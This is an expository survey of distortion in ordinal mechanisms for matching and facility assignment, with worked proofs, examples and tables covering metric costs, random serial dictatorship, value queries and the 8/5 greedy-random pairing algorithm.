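# Approximating optimal outcomes from rankings alone: facility location, matching and clustering

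## What a ranking tells about distances, and how the loss is measured

Families rank schools, tenants rank flats, and reviewers rank the papers they would like to read. A central office then turns these lists into an assignment. Each list may reflect numbers, such as the length of the journey to each school, and the office would usually like the total of those numbers to be small, but it receives only the rankings. Ordinal approximation, a field between economics and computer science, studies how close an assignment computed from the rankings alone can come to the best assignment under the hidden numbers. Researchers measure the shortfall by a ratio called the distortion.

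Suppose a town has exactly as many school places as pupils, and each family ranks the schools from nearest to farthest without giving the distances. A pupil who ranks Hill School above River School may live next door to Hill School or almost exactly halfway between the two. The ranking is the same in both cases, but going to River School instead of Hill School would make the first pupil's journey much longer and the second pupil's only slightly longer.

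### The model

There are n *agents* (here the pupils) and n *items* (the school places), and each item goes to exactly one agent. A school with thirty places counts as thirty items at the same location. Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2023) explain this reduction in *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences*. An option that may serve several agents, or that someone must first decide whether to open, is usually called a *facility*.

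Agents and items lie in a *metric*, which gives a distance d(x,y) between every two of them. Distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality d(x,y) ≤ d(x,z) + d(z,y), so a detour through z is never shorter than the direct route. Two agents can be at the same point, with distance zero between them. Distance need not be physical. For example, it can be the gap between a paper and a reviewer's expertise, one of the uses Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026) have in mind in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*.

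A matching M gives each agent a one item M(a), and its cost is the sum of the distances d(a, M(a)). OPT(d) is the minimum cost of a matching under d. A *full-information algorithm*, which has access to every distance, can find a minimum-cost matching exactly and quickly by textbook methods. For this problem, any loss an ordinal mechanism has relative to OPT is therefore due to missing information, and more computing time would not help.

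An *ordinal mechanism* receives only σ, the collection of all the agents' rankings. A metric d is *consistent* with σ if no agent ranks an item above a strictly nearer one; agents may break ties either way. Infinitely many metrics are consistent with any given σ, and the mechanism f must return the same matching f(σ) whichever of them is the true one. Its distortion is the worst ratio that can result:

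distortion(f) = sup { cost(f(σ), d) / OPT(d) : d consistent with σ }

The supremum is over all rankings σ and all metrics d consistent with them. The definition uses a supremum rather than a maximum because in some cases the ratio approaches a limit without reaching it. The smallest possible distortion is 1, for a mechanism that is always optimal.

A mechanism may also use randomness. Its expected cost is the sum over all pairs of p(a,b)·d(a,b), where p(a,b) is the probability that agent a receives item b. *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors* (2026) defines such a mechanism as having distortion D if its expected cost is at most D times OPT under every consistent metric. Randomness can help because the worst metric may depend on the probabilities but not on the random outcome.

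Some problems have benefits in place of costs. Agent i then has a value v(i,x) for each item x and ranks the most valuable first, and the aim is a large total. The fraction turns over, so that the result is again at least 1:

distortion(f) = sup { OPT(v) / value(f(σ), v) : v consistent with σ }

### Why an order carries numerical information

A *blind* algorithm runs without the numerical weights, and in the extreme case without the rankings too, as when an office draws a matching at random. *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) considers two places, x and y, and two agents whose preferences are completely unknown to the algorithm. Suppose it sends agent 1 to x and agent 2 to y. Agent 1 may live exactly at y and agent 2 exactly at x. The best matching then has a total distance of zero and the chosen one has a positive total, so no finite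 ratio bounds the loss. Choosing by coin toss doesn't help, because it picks the wrong matching half the time and its expected total distance is still positive. If each agent had ranked the two places, the algorithm could have avoided the mistake, because each would have put the place where they live first.

Lists alone are not enough to bound the loss, though. Suppose the costs are arbitrary numbers that need not come from a metric, and two agents both rank item A above item B. One agent has cost 0 for A and 1 for B, the other has cost 0 for A and 1,000 for B, and the lists do not show which is which. If the mechanism gives A to the first agent, the total cost is 1,000 when it could have been 1, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes the loss as large as we like. The same problem arises when agents have values instead of costs. Without a metric, an ordinal mechanism needs some *normalisation*,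 such as the rule that each agent's values add up to 1, before any bound is possible.

The triangle inequality rules this example out. An agent with cost 0 for A stands at A. If both agents stand at A, they are equally far from B, so their costs for B cannot be 1 and 1,000.

The general form of this remark is the one inequality on which most proofs in the metric setting rest. Suppose agent i prefers W to X, so that d(i,W) ≤ d(i,X). Going from W to X by way of the agent gives

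d(W,X) ≤ d(W,i) + d(i,X) ≤ 2·d(i,X).

If two schools are 6 kilometres apart, a pupil who prefers one must live at least 3 kilometres from the other. Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, state this as the lower bound d(i,X) ≥ d(W,X)/2, where i is the pupil, W the preferred school and X the other school. They take the bound from *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015), which introduced metric costs.

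A lower bound on one agent's distance is useful because it is often a lower bound on OPT. Suppose the best matching sends i to X although i prefers W. Then OPT includes d(i,X), which is at least half of d(W,X). If the mechanism sends another agent j to X when j should have gone to W, j's distance increases by at most d(W,X), and hence by at most 2·d(i,X). The bound on the total loss gets weaker when many errors have to be bounded using the same d(i,X).

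Rankings do not contain the scale of the distances, since multiplying every distance by ten leaves every ranking unchanged. This is a good reason to measure the loss by a ratio, which also stays the same, whereas a loss in kilometres would grow tenfold. It is also impossible to tell from rankings whether the distances behind them form a metric. Anshelevich and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that every possible collection of rankings is consistent with some metric. One construction puts each agent at distance 1 + k/n from its k-th choice and sets all other distances to 2. Every distance then lies between 1 and 2, so no distance exceeds the sum of two others and the triangle inequality holds. Assuming a metric therefore excludes no rankings and only restricts the distances that could have produced them.

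### Two agents, two items, and a factor of 3

Rankings do not fully determine distances, even with two agents and two items. In one example, the items are at points 0 and 2 on a line, and the agents are at 0 and 1. The agent at 0 ranks the item at 0 first. The agent at 1 is equally far from both items and breaks the tie by also ranking the item at 0 first. There are two possible matchings.

| Who gets the item at 0 | Cost to the agent at 0 | Cost to the agent at 1 | Total |
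|---|---|---|---|
| The agent at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent at 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Agents 1 and 2 submit identical lists, and a deterministic mechanism gives the popular item to one of them, say agent 1. The lists are consistent with a metric that places agent 1 at 1 and agent 2 at 0, in which this choice gives a total distance of 3 while the optimum is 1. If the mechanism favours agent 2 instead, swapping the agents' positions produces the same ratio. Every deterministic ordinal mechanism therefore has distortion at least 3. Moving the middle agent to 1 − ε, for a small ε > 0, removes the tie in that agent's preferences. The totals become 1 + ε and 3 − ε, and their ratio approaches 3 as ε shrinks.

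For two agents 3 is also the ceiling. If the lists have different first choices, each agent gets its favourite and the result is optimal. If both put A first, let the mechanism give A to agent 1 and B to agent 2, and suppose the opposite would have been best, so that OPT = d(2,A) + d(1,B). Agent 2 can reach B by way of A and then agent 1:

d(2,B) ≤ d(2,A) + d(1,A) + d(1,B).

Agent 1 prefers A, so d(1,A) ≤ d(1,B). Adding agent 1's cost d(1,A) therefore gives a total of at most d(2,A) + 3·d(1,B), which is no more than 3·OPT. So with two agents, the worst ratio is infinite without the preference lists, 3 with them, and 1 with the distances.

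A fair coin lowers the 3 to 2, since the cost is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, and a biased coin does worse on one of the two placements. The gain from randomising shrinks as the number of agents grows. Put n − 1 agents and n − 1 items at 0, one agent at 1 and the last item at 2, and let all the lists be identical. The best matching gives the far item to the agent at 1. Some agent receives that item with probability at most 1/n, and if that agent is the one at 1, the expected cost is at least 3 − 2/n. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove lower bounds of 3 for deterministic mechanisms and 3 − 2/n for randomised ones, both for the total distance and for other objectives such as the largest single distance.

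A similar example works with normalised values. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) compares people who are indifferent between two outcomes with people who care a great deal, and its numbers also apply to matching. One agent has value 1 for A and 0 for B, the other has 1/2 for each, and both rank A first. Giving A to the first agent yields a total value of 3/2, while giving it to the second yields 1/2, again a factor of 3.

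### Why not simply ask for the numbers?

The word "distortion" in this sense comes from *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006). The paper studies software agents that, unlike people, usually assign an exact utility to every candidate but must vote by ranking them. Converting the utilities into a ranking distorts the preferences and with them the total welfare of the outcome.

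With people, the difficulty comes earlier, in producing the numbers at all. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account, drawing on behavioural economics and decision analysis. People find it hard to construct utilities and burdensome to state them precisely, but most can easily compare two options. Anshelevich and Zhu give the example of a voter who would have to report a cost of exactly 2.35 for a candidate's victory. People's choices also reveal an order, often without anyone having to ask.

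Distances on a map are a harder case for this argument, because they are well-defined numbers and, as Anari and colleagues concede, school districts often know where pupils live. They reply that distance from home may be the wrong measure. A family may want a school near a parent's workplace, and its ranking reflects that with no extra question. Other participants would rather not reveal where they are. Some mechanisms also use a little more information than the rankings, for instance through a *distance query*, a request for one exact distance.

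All of this assumes that people rank honestly. A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent can gain by reporting a false ranking. This is an additional requirement beyond low distortion.

### What a worst-case ratio covers

A distortion of at most 3 means that the outcome's objective value is at most three times the optimum for any distances consistent with the rankings. This guarantee doesn't depend on an estimated distribution of addresses or a model of the town. Anshelevich and colleagues, in the 2015 paper, compare distortion to the competitive ratio of online algorithms, which decide without knowing the future and are judged against the best decision in hindsight. The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the distances form a metric. Earlier results on voting with arbitrary utilities had found very high or unbounded distortion, and assuming a metric reduced it to small constants for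 several voting rules.

The guarantee bounds only the total distance, so a single pupil may travel far more than three times as far as under the best matching. For a randomised mechanism, it bounds only the average total over the mechanism's random choices. Adding up costs also makes sense only if different people's costs are on the same scale. Distances in kilometres are, but for strength of feeling this is an assumption, and Boutilier and colleagues list the comparison of utilities between people among the premises that do not hold in every setting.

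The ratio also does not describe a typical case. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study; the other two use a known distribution of utilities or samples from one. In matching, the worst-case distortion over normalised values grows without limit as agents are added, but it can be much lower when every agent draws its values for the items independently from the same distribution. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) proves that no ordinal mechanism can then have a distortion below e/(e−1), about 1.58, even if its designer knows the distribution. It also gives a mechanism that attains this figure for a whole family of distributions without using information about which one applies.

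## Matching by value without distances, 2014 to 2026

The task is still to give each of n agents one of n items, but the goal is now to maximize total value. Without a metric, one agent's values don't constrain another's. *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, gives the example of a manager allocating offices in a medical building to doctors who have ranked them. One doctor's value for the corner office puts no limit on a colleague's value for it.

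### Unrestricted values

When costs are arbitrary numbers, a deterministic mechanism's loss can be unbounded even with just two agents who have the same favourite. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) note in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* that the same holds for values.

A uniformly random matching does better, with distortion at most n. Each agent receives each item with probability 1/n, so the expected total is 1/n times the sum of all n² values, which include the n values that make up OPT. No randomised ordinal mechanism has lower distortion. If all agents submit the same list, some agent receives the top item with probability at most 1/n. If that agent values the item at V and every other value is 0, the optimum is V and the mechanism's expected total is at most V/n.

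So in the worst case, using the rankings gives no better guarantee here than a random matching, which ignores them. Random matching had no finite bound for costs, but with values, even a small chance of a large gain adds to the expected total.

### Values that add up to 1

To get further, researchers normalise the values. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, interpret the values as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers that represent a person's choices between lotteries. These have no natural zero or unit, so adding them across people requires a convention. One convention makes each agent's values sum to 1, and another sets the favourite item at 1 and the least favourite at 0. The paper's main bounds hold under both. Either convention is a substantial assumption, because it gives someone who hardly cares about offices the same weight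 as someone who cares a great deal.

For deterministic mechanisms the distortion is finite when each agent's values sum to 1, but Amanatidis and colleagues prove that the best possible is of order n². The upper bound has a short proof. An agent's n values average 1/n, so the favourite item is worth at least 1/n. Any mechanism that gives at least one agent a first choice therefore achieves a total value of at least 1/n, while OPT is at most n, so the distortion is at most n².

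For the other half, all agents rank item A first, and they come in pairs that share a second choice. Whatever matching the mechanism returns, the following values are consistent with the lists. The agent who receives A has value 1/n for everything. An agent who receives their second choice values only A. Everyone else receives neither A nor their second choice, and has value 1/2 for each. Here is an example with four agents.

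| Agent | Ranking | Receives | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Value for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | A, C, B, D | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A, C, B, D | D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The mechanism's total is 1/4. Giving A to agent 3, C to agent 4, B to agent 1 and D to agent 2 would yield 7/4, seven times as much. With 100 agents, the mechanism's total is 1/100 and the optimum is at least 24.5, at least 2,450 times as much.

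This construction needs to know the matching before it sets the values, and a random draw takes that knowledge away. In *random serial dictatorship* (RSD), agents choose one at a time in a uniformly random order, each taking the favourite item still free. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that its distortion is of order √n and that no ordinal mechanism achieves a better order. (When the numbers are distances to be kept small, RSD does much worse, with a distortion that Charikar and colleagues show can be close to n.)

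A slightly simplified version of their example shows why √n is unavoidable. It has 100 agents in ten groups of ten, ten popular items and 90 unpopular ones. Members of a group submit identical lists, with their group's popular item first, then the other popular items, then the rest. In each group, one member values the group's item at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other nine value each popular item at 1/10. Giving each group's item to the member who values it at 1 yields a total value of 10.

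An ordinal mechanism cannot distinguish between the members of a group. Some member receives the group's item with probability at most 1/10, and that member may be the single-minded one. The item then yields a value of 1 with probability at most 1/10, and a value of at most 1/10 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.19. The ten popular items together yield at most 1.9, so the ratio is above 5.2. With n agents and √n popular items, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least √n/2.

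The proof that RSD never does worse than order √n combines two guarantees:

- **A total of at least 1.** An agent whose turn comes in position ℓ gets an item at least as good as their ℓ-th choice, since only ℓ − 1 items have gone. Every position has probability 1/n, so each agent expects at least 1/n of the sum of their values, which is 1/n. Over n agents this adds up to 1, and the ratio is at most OPT.
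- **A total of about k²/(4n).** Suppose the optimum gives k agents a value close to 1 and the others almost nothing. Each turn removes at most two of these k agents from contention: the one who chooses, and the one whose intended item has just gone. After ℓ turns at least k − 2ℓ remain, so the next agent is one of them with probability at least (k − 2ℓ)/n. Summing over the first k/2 turns gives about k²/(4n), and the ratio is at most about 4n/k.

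The smaller of k and 4n/k is never more than 2√n. Most of the remaining proof justifies the assumption that values are close to 0 or 1. An ordinal mechanism's probabilities do not change when an agent's middling values all shift up or down together without altering the ranking. The ratio is then a quotient of two linear functions of the shift, so it is worst at one end of the allowed range. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues make this argument for values between 0 and 1 and transfer the result to values that sum to 1, losing only a constant factor.

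RSD is also truthful, because an agent's list doesn't affect when their turn comes, and they do best by taking their favorite remaining item. The 2014 paper shows that no truthful mechanism has an approximation ratio better than order √n, even if it collects every agent's numerical values. Requiring truthfulness therefore worsens the best achievable ratio as much, up to a constant factor, as using only rankings.

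Using reported values can still improve the constant. With three agents who each value their favourite item at 1 and their least favourite at 0, RSD has distortion 3/2, the best possible for an ordinal mechanism. A truthful mechanism that also uses the reported value α of the middle item reaches about 1.43. Agents still come in random order, but the first enters a lottery instead of choosing freely. The lottery gives them their favourite with probability (6 − 2α³)/8, the middle item with probability (1 + 3α²)/8, and the last item otherwise. The next agent takes the better of the two remaining items. If the first agent's true middle value is a, reporting α gives an expected value of (6 − 2α³ + a(1 + 3α²))/8, which is largest at α = a.

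### Asking for a few values

A *value query* gives a mechanism an agent's exact value for one item, in addition to the rankings. The mechanisms below need neither randomness nor normalisation. Each queries every agent's value for their favourite item, because otherwise it could miss an arbitrarily large value. These queries alone bring the distortion down to order n, and no deterministic mechanism with one query per agent can do better.

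Amanatidis and colleagues use further queries to find where each agent's values drop. In the simplest version, the mechanism queries an agent's top value v and then looks for the last item on the agent's list worth at least v/√n. The list runs from best to worst, so binary search finds this item with about log₂ n queries. The mechanism then records v for the favourite, v/√n for the other items down to that point, and 0 for the rest, and computes the best matching for these values.

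The error has two sources. Items recorded as 0 are worth less than v/√n to their agents, so n of them together are worth less than √n times v, the largest top value, which the mechanism can always secure. The other items are worth at most √n times their recorded values. Adding the two gives a distortion of at most 2√n. Using λ thresholds instead of one reduces the distortion to 2n^{1/(λ+1)} but requires 1 + λ + λ·log₂ n queries per agent. For 1,024 agents, 12 queries per agent guarantee a distortion of at most 64, and 100 queries per agent guarantee at most 4. The bound grows at the same rate in n even if agents misstate their values by a constant factor.

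Agents may find it hard to give even one numerical value, so it helps to ask for as few as possible. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) achieves distortion of order √n with two queries per agent. The first query asks for the value of the agent's favourite item. To choose the item for the second, the mechanism makes √n copies of every item and lets the agents choose in turn, in any fixed order. It then asks each agent i for the value of the provisional item A(i) they chose. Finally, it returns the matching with the highest total value, counting any values it has not learned as 0.

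Compared with an optimal matching that gives each agent i the item X(i), the mechanism loses nothing on agents whose value for X(i) it has learned. The other agents fall into two groups.

Some agents like A(i) at least as much as X(i). At most √n of them share the same provisional item, and the mechanism could give each such item to whoever in the group values it most. These agents therefore contribute at most √n times the mechanism's total to OPT. The remaining agents prefer X(i) to A(i), so earlier agents must have taken all √n copies of X(i). The items X(i) are all different, so each remaining agent corresponds to √n separate earlier choices. With only n agents, there can be at most √n remaining agents. Each of them values X(i) no more than their favourite item, whose value the mechanism knows and could have secured. Altogether the distortion is at most 1 + 2√n.

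In 2025 Ebadian and Shah extended the idea to λ queries, with distortion λ·n^{1/λ}. Their mechanism repeats the provisional choice λ times, with fewer copies of each item each time. It starts with n copies, so that everyone gets and reports on a favourite, then uses n^{1−1/λ}, then n^{1−2/λ}, and so on. For 1,000 agents and three queries, it uses 1,000, 100 and then 10 copies of each item, and guarantees a distortion of at most 30.

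In each round the agents choose in order of their previous answers, largest first. If an agent misses an item in the round with 100 copies, then 100 agents with previous answers at least as large took it first. The agents who miss their optimal item in that round therefore account for at most 1/100 of the total of the previous answers. The previous round had 1,000 copies, so its choices split into 1,000 matchings, and the best of these is worth at least 1/1,000 of that total. The loss from this round is therefore at most 10 times the value of that matching, where 10 is the ratio between the two numbers of copies. The same reasoning applies to every round, and the λ losses add up.

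This order is the best possible for any constant λ, because Amanatidis and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order n^{1/λ}/λ. In their construction, all agents submit the same list. The items form λ + 1 blocks, each n^{1/λ} times as large as the one before, and a query about an item returns a value inversely proportional to the size of its block. After λ queries to an agent, at least one block remains unqueried, and the agent's true values there may be n^{1/λ} times as high as this rule gives. Enough agents can have these higher values for a much better matching to exist.

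Ebadian and Shah's guarantee stops improving at around log n queries, where the distortion is of order log n. Constant distortion requires at least order log n queries per agent, and the best known method uses order log² n. The optimal number between these bounds is an open problem. Ebadian and Shah's mechanism also has a practical drawback, since each round of questions depends on every agent's answers to the previous round.

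*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* studies threshold questions, in which agents list the items worth more to them than a stated amount. The distortion is again a root of n, with a higher root for more thresholds. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) studies a much easier problem. Agents on two sides have preferences over each other, and the mechanism may return only stable matchings, in which no two agents would both rather have each other than their partners. One query per agent gives a distortion of 2, although going below 2 is hard even with more queries.

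### Values drawn at random

The instances behind these lower bounds are contrived. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* considers random values instead and proves that the best possible distortion is e/(e−1), about 1.58. Agents may also take several items, as students do when they register for courses. Agent i has a quota of b_i items, and the quotas add up to the number of items m. Distortion here is the average optimal total value divided by the mechanism's average total value, for the worst choice of quotas and distributions.

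The lower bound already holds when each agent gets one item. Let each value be 1 with probability 1/n² and 0 otherwise. On average, about one agent has a value of 1, almost always for a single item, which that agent ranks first. The optimal total is therefore close to 1 on average. The mechanism can collect this value only by giving that agent their first choice, but the rankings don't reveal which agent it is. Because first choices are random, about 1/e of the items are nobody's first choice. At most about 1 − 1/e of the agents can then get their first choice, so the mechanism's average total is at most about 1 − 1/e.

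A simple rule achieves this ratio when each agent takes one item. It gives each item to a random agent among those who rank it first, then assigns the remaining items in any way. On average, n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n) items are ranked first by at least one agent, so by symmetry each agent gets their first choice with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 1 − 1/e. No matching can give an agent more than the value of their first choice, so the distortion is at most e/(e−1).

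With unequal quotas, agents who claim many items would crowd out those who claim few. The paper's mechanism, Random Survivors, corrects for this by removing agent i with probability (b_i − 1)/(3m). An agent who wants one item always stays in, and one who wants half of all the items is removed about one time in six. Each item then goes to a random remaining agent who has it among their top b_i. Every agent receives each of their top b_i items with probability at least 1 − 1/e, which guarantees a ratio of at most 1.58. The mechanism needs to know only which items are in each agent's top b_i, not their order. For some quotas, a ratio well below 1.58 is possible, and the ratio of Random Survivors is at least 1.5 times larger. A refined version stays within a factor of 1.076 of the best possible ratio for every list of quotas.

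The distributions may differ between agents, and an agent's values for different items may depend on each other. However, every set of b_i items must be equally likely to be agent i's favourite set, independently of the other agents. This rules out a corner office that most of the doctors want. The √n and n² lower bounds come from competition for a few popular items, so the constant 1.58 applies to markets where tastes are spread evenly over the items.

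## Maximum-weight matching from rankings, 2015 to 2016

When doctors rank offices, only one side gives rankings. Rankings carry much more information when agents rank one another and the two members of a pair share a single value. Suppose a teacher wants to pair students for a project so that partners' skills differ as much as possible. Each student can list the classmates who would complement them best, even if nobody could put a number on the differences. In *Blind, Greedy, and Random*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2018) study how much total difference the teacher can achieve using only these lists. They published a shorter version in 2016.

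There are n agents, with n even, and every two agents x and y have a hidden *weight* w(x,y), which is the same for both. Each agent ranks all the others from largest weight to smallest. The goal is to form n/2 pairs with the largest possible total weight, OPT. If the weights are known, an algorithm can find OPT exactly in polynomial time.

The weights obey the triangle inequality. In the teacher's case they are distances between sets of skills, and the students want partners who are far away. Weights can also measure friendship, if a friend of a friend is always a friend to some degree. Anshelevich and Sekar express this as w(i,k) ≥ α·(w(i,j) + w(j,k)) for every three agents, and show that the triangle inequality follows whenever α is at least 1/3. An α that high is a demanding condition, because it requires the strongest friendship among any three people to be at most twice as strong as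 the weakest.

### Undominated edges

A pair of agents is called an *edge*. Within a group of agents, an edge (x,y) is *undominated* if no edge from x or y to another member of the group weighs more. Every group has at least one undominated edge, its heaviest.

A mechanism can find an undominated edge from the rankings by starting with any agent and moving to that agent's favourite in the group, then to the favourite's favourite, and so on. The group is finite, so the walk eventually returns to an agent it has already visited. If two agents are each other's favourites, their edge is undominated. If the walk enters a longer cycle instead, each agent on it likes the next one at least as much as the previous one, so the weights never fall from one step to the next. The cycle ends where it began, so all its weights must be equal. Each edge on the cycle therefore has the largest weight available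 to both of its agents and is undominated.

An undominated edge need not be the heaviest, but it always weighs at least half as much as any other edge in the group. Let (x,y) be undominated and (a,b) any other edge. Going from a to b by way of x gives

w(a,b) ≤ w(a,x) + w(x,b) ≤ 2·w(x,y),

because neither of x's edges in the middle weighs more than (x,y). The factor of 2 is the best possible. Suppose a class consists of couples who rank each other first, and one couple has weight 2 while every other edge in the class has weight 1. All the couples' edges are undominated, and the lists do not reveal which one is heavier.

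### Greedy pairing

The greedy rule takes an undominated edge, removes its two agents, and repeats this with the remaining agents. Several edges may be undominated at once, but without ties it doesn't matter which one the rule takes first. Removing other agents only removes competitors, so an undominated edge stays undominated until the rule takes it. The rule therefore produces the same matching as always taking the heaviest remaining edge, but without using the weights. This matching is stable, and *The Distortion of Stable Matching* notes that strict preferences based on shared values allow only one stable matching.

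The greedy matching weighs at least half of OPT. For any edge (x,y) of the best matching, the first greedy edge to include x or y is undominated when it is chosen. Since (x,y) is still available at that point, the greedy edge weighs at least as much as (x,y). We charge (x,y) to that greedy edge. Each greedy edge has only two agents, and each agent belongs to one edge of the best matching, so a greedy edge receives at most two charges. OPT is therefore at most twice the greedy total.

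This argument only requires comparing (x,y) with another edge of x or of y, and the agent shared by both edges ranks them in its list. To assign offices, the mechanism would have to compare two doctors' values for the same office, and neither doctor's list contains that comparison. This is why the distortion for offices grows with √n even when values are normalised, while here it is 2 without normalisation.

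A class of six specialists and six generalists shows that greedy pairing can achieve only about half the maximum weight. The generalists all have the same skills, so the weight between any two of them is 0. The weight between a specialist and a generalist is 1, and the weight between two specialists is very slightly more. The specialists therefore rank one another first, and the greedy rule pairs them up for a total weight of about 3. It then pairs the generalists with each other, which adds nothing. Pairing each specialist with a generalist would give 6.

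### Random pairing

A uniformly random matching, which ignores the rankings, also reaches half of OPT on average. Let S be the total weight of all edges in the class. Each agent is equally likely to be matched with any of the n − 1 others, so each edge appears with probability 1/(n−1), and the expected weight of the matching is S/(n−1).

To bound OPT, take an edge (x,y) of the best matching and go from x to y by way of an agent z:

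w(x,y) ≤ w(x,z) + w(z,y).

Average this over all n possible agents z, and then add up the results for the edges of the best matching. Each agent belongs to exactly one of these edges, so the right-hand side adds up every agent's weights to everyone else and divides by n. That counts each edge in the class twice, and OPT is at most 2S/n. This is less than twice the expected weight of the random matching. (The detour shows only that random pairs are heavy enough on average, which is of no help when the weights are costs to be kept small.)

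Random pairing does worst in a class with as many programmers as designers, where the weight is 1 between a programmer and a designer and 0 between two students of the same kind. The best matching pairs every programmer with a designer. Random pairing gives each programmer a designer only about half the time, so its distortion is 2(n−1)/n, which approaches 2 in large classes. The greedy rule finds the best matching here because every student ranks the other kind first. In a class of specialists and generalists, random pairing does much better than the greedy rule, since a pair has weight 0 only if both members are generalists.

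### The 1.6 algorithm

In their main result, Anshelevich and Sekar combine the two rules to reduce the distortion to 8/5. This works because the greedy rule can stop early, as its first n/3 edges, which match two thirds of the agents, already weigh at least half of OPT.

The proof refines the charging argument. With 12 students, the best matching has six edges, and the greedy rule stops after four, leaving four students over. At most two edges of the best matching are untouched, meaning that both of their students are left over. If there are exactly two, each of the other four can be charged to a greedy edge that is at least as heavy, with at most two charges per greedy edge. Those four edges therefore weigh at most twice as much as the two heaviest greedy edges combined. Both untouched edges were available every time the greedy rule took an edge, so each weighs at most twice as much as every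 greedy edge. Together they weigh at most twice as much as the two lightest greedy edges combined. OPT is therefore at most twice the weight of the four greedy edges. The same argument works with fewer untouched edges and for larger classes.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pair agents greedily until two thirds of them have partners. Call these agents the top group and the remaining third the bottom group.
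2. Toss a fair coin.
3. On heads, use the completion *Keep*: keep all the greedy pairs and pair the bottom group at random among themselves.
4. On tails, use the completion *Split*: choose half of the greedy pairs at random and keep them. Split up the others, and pair their members at random with the bottom group.

With 12 students, Keep adds two random pairs to the four greedy pairs. Split keeps two of the greedy pairs and matches the four students from the other two with the four in the bottom group.

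The coin toss works because at least one of the completions must do well. If the edges inside the bottom group are heavy, Keep collects a good share of them. If they are light, then by the triangle inequality the edges between the two groups must have a large total weight, and Split collects a share of that weight.

Let β be 3/n times the total weight of the edges inside the bottom group, and γ be 3/n times the total weight of the edges between the top and bottom groups.

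Keep has all the greedy edges, which weigh at least OPT/2. The bottom group has n/3 members, so each edge inside it appears with probability slightly above 3/n. Hence

E[Keep] ≥ OPT/2 + β.

Split retains each greedy edge with probability 1/2, which gives at least OPT/4. It releases each top agent with probability 1/2, and a released agent gets any particular bottom agent with probability 3/n. Hence

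E[Split] ≥ OPT/4 + γ/2.

The detour argument connects β and γ. This time, send each edge of the best matching on a detour through the agents of the bottom group only, and average over these n/3 agents. Adding up over the best matching counts each edge between the groups once and each edge inside the bottom group twice, so

OPT ≤ γ + 2β.

It follows that γ/2 is at least OPT/2 − β, and therefore

E[Split] ≥ (3/4)·OPT − β.

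The average of the two completions is at least

½·(OPT/2 + β) + ½·((3/4)·OPT − β) = (5/8)·OPT,

so the distortion is at most 8/5. A mechanism that saw the weights would simply return the heavier of the two matchings. The ordinal mechanism doesn't know β, and a fair coin makes β cancel out. If n is not a multiple of 6, the groups cannot have exactly these sizes, and the guarantee is worse by an amount that vanishes as n grows.

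For the two classes of 12 students, the expected total weights are as follows.

| Rule | Programmers and designers | Specialists and generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Best matching | 6 | 6 |
| Greedy pairing | 6 | 3 |
| Random pairing | 3.27 | 4.64 |
| Keep | 5.33 | 3 |
| Split | 4 | 4.5 |
| Fair coin between Keep and Split | 4.67 | 3.75 |

For the specialists and generalists, the ratio is 6/3.75, which is exactly 1.6. The analysis of this algorithm is therefore tight, so a better guarantee would require a different algorithm.

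### Four agents and two lower bounds

Anshelevich and Sekar also show how well any ordinal mechanism can hope to do, using just four agents with these lists:

- a: b, c, d
- b: a, d, c
- c: a, b, d
- d: b, a, c

Four agents can form three matchings. Agent a prefers c to d and b prefers d to c, so w(a,c) ≥ w(a,d) and w(b,d) ≥ w(b,c). The matching {ad, bc} is therefore never better than {ac, bd}, which leaves two matchings to choose between. Both of the following weightings are consistent with the lists and obey the triangle inequality.

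| Matching | c and d have weight 0, all other edges 1 | a and b have weight 2, all other edges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {ab, cd} | 1 | 3 |
| {ac, bd} | 2 | 2 |

If a deterministic mechanism returns {ab, cd}, it gets half of the optimum under the weights in the left-hand column. If it returns {ac, bd}, it gets 2 under the weights in the right-hand column, where the optimum is 3. In either case, its distortion is at least 3/2.

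A randomised mechanism can choose {ab, cd} with some probability p. Its expected weight is then 2 − p in the left-hand column, where the optimum is 2, and 2 + p in the right-hand column, where the optimum is 3. Raising p helps in one case and hurts in the other, so the best choice makes the two ratios equal:

2/(2 − p) = 3/(2 + p).

The solution is p = 2/5, and both ratios are then 5/4. No randomised ordinal mechanism can have a distortion below 1.25.

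The best possible distortion is higher if the teacher needs only k pairs. The greedy rule, stopped after k edges, still has distortion 2 against the best k pairs. For small k, even a randomised mechanism cannot do better. In the class of couples, if the teacher wants a single pair and one couple among many has weight 2, any mechanism will probably choose a couple of weight 1.

### Without the triangle inequality

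The greedy rule's distortion stays at 2 when the weights are arbitrary, because the proof doesn't use the triangle inequality. Random pairing loses its guarantee, because if one edge has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, a random matching includes the weight-1 edge with probability only 1/(n−1).

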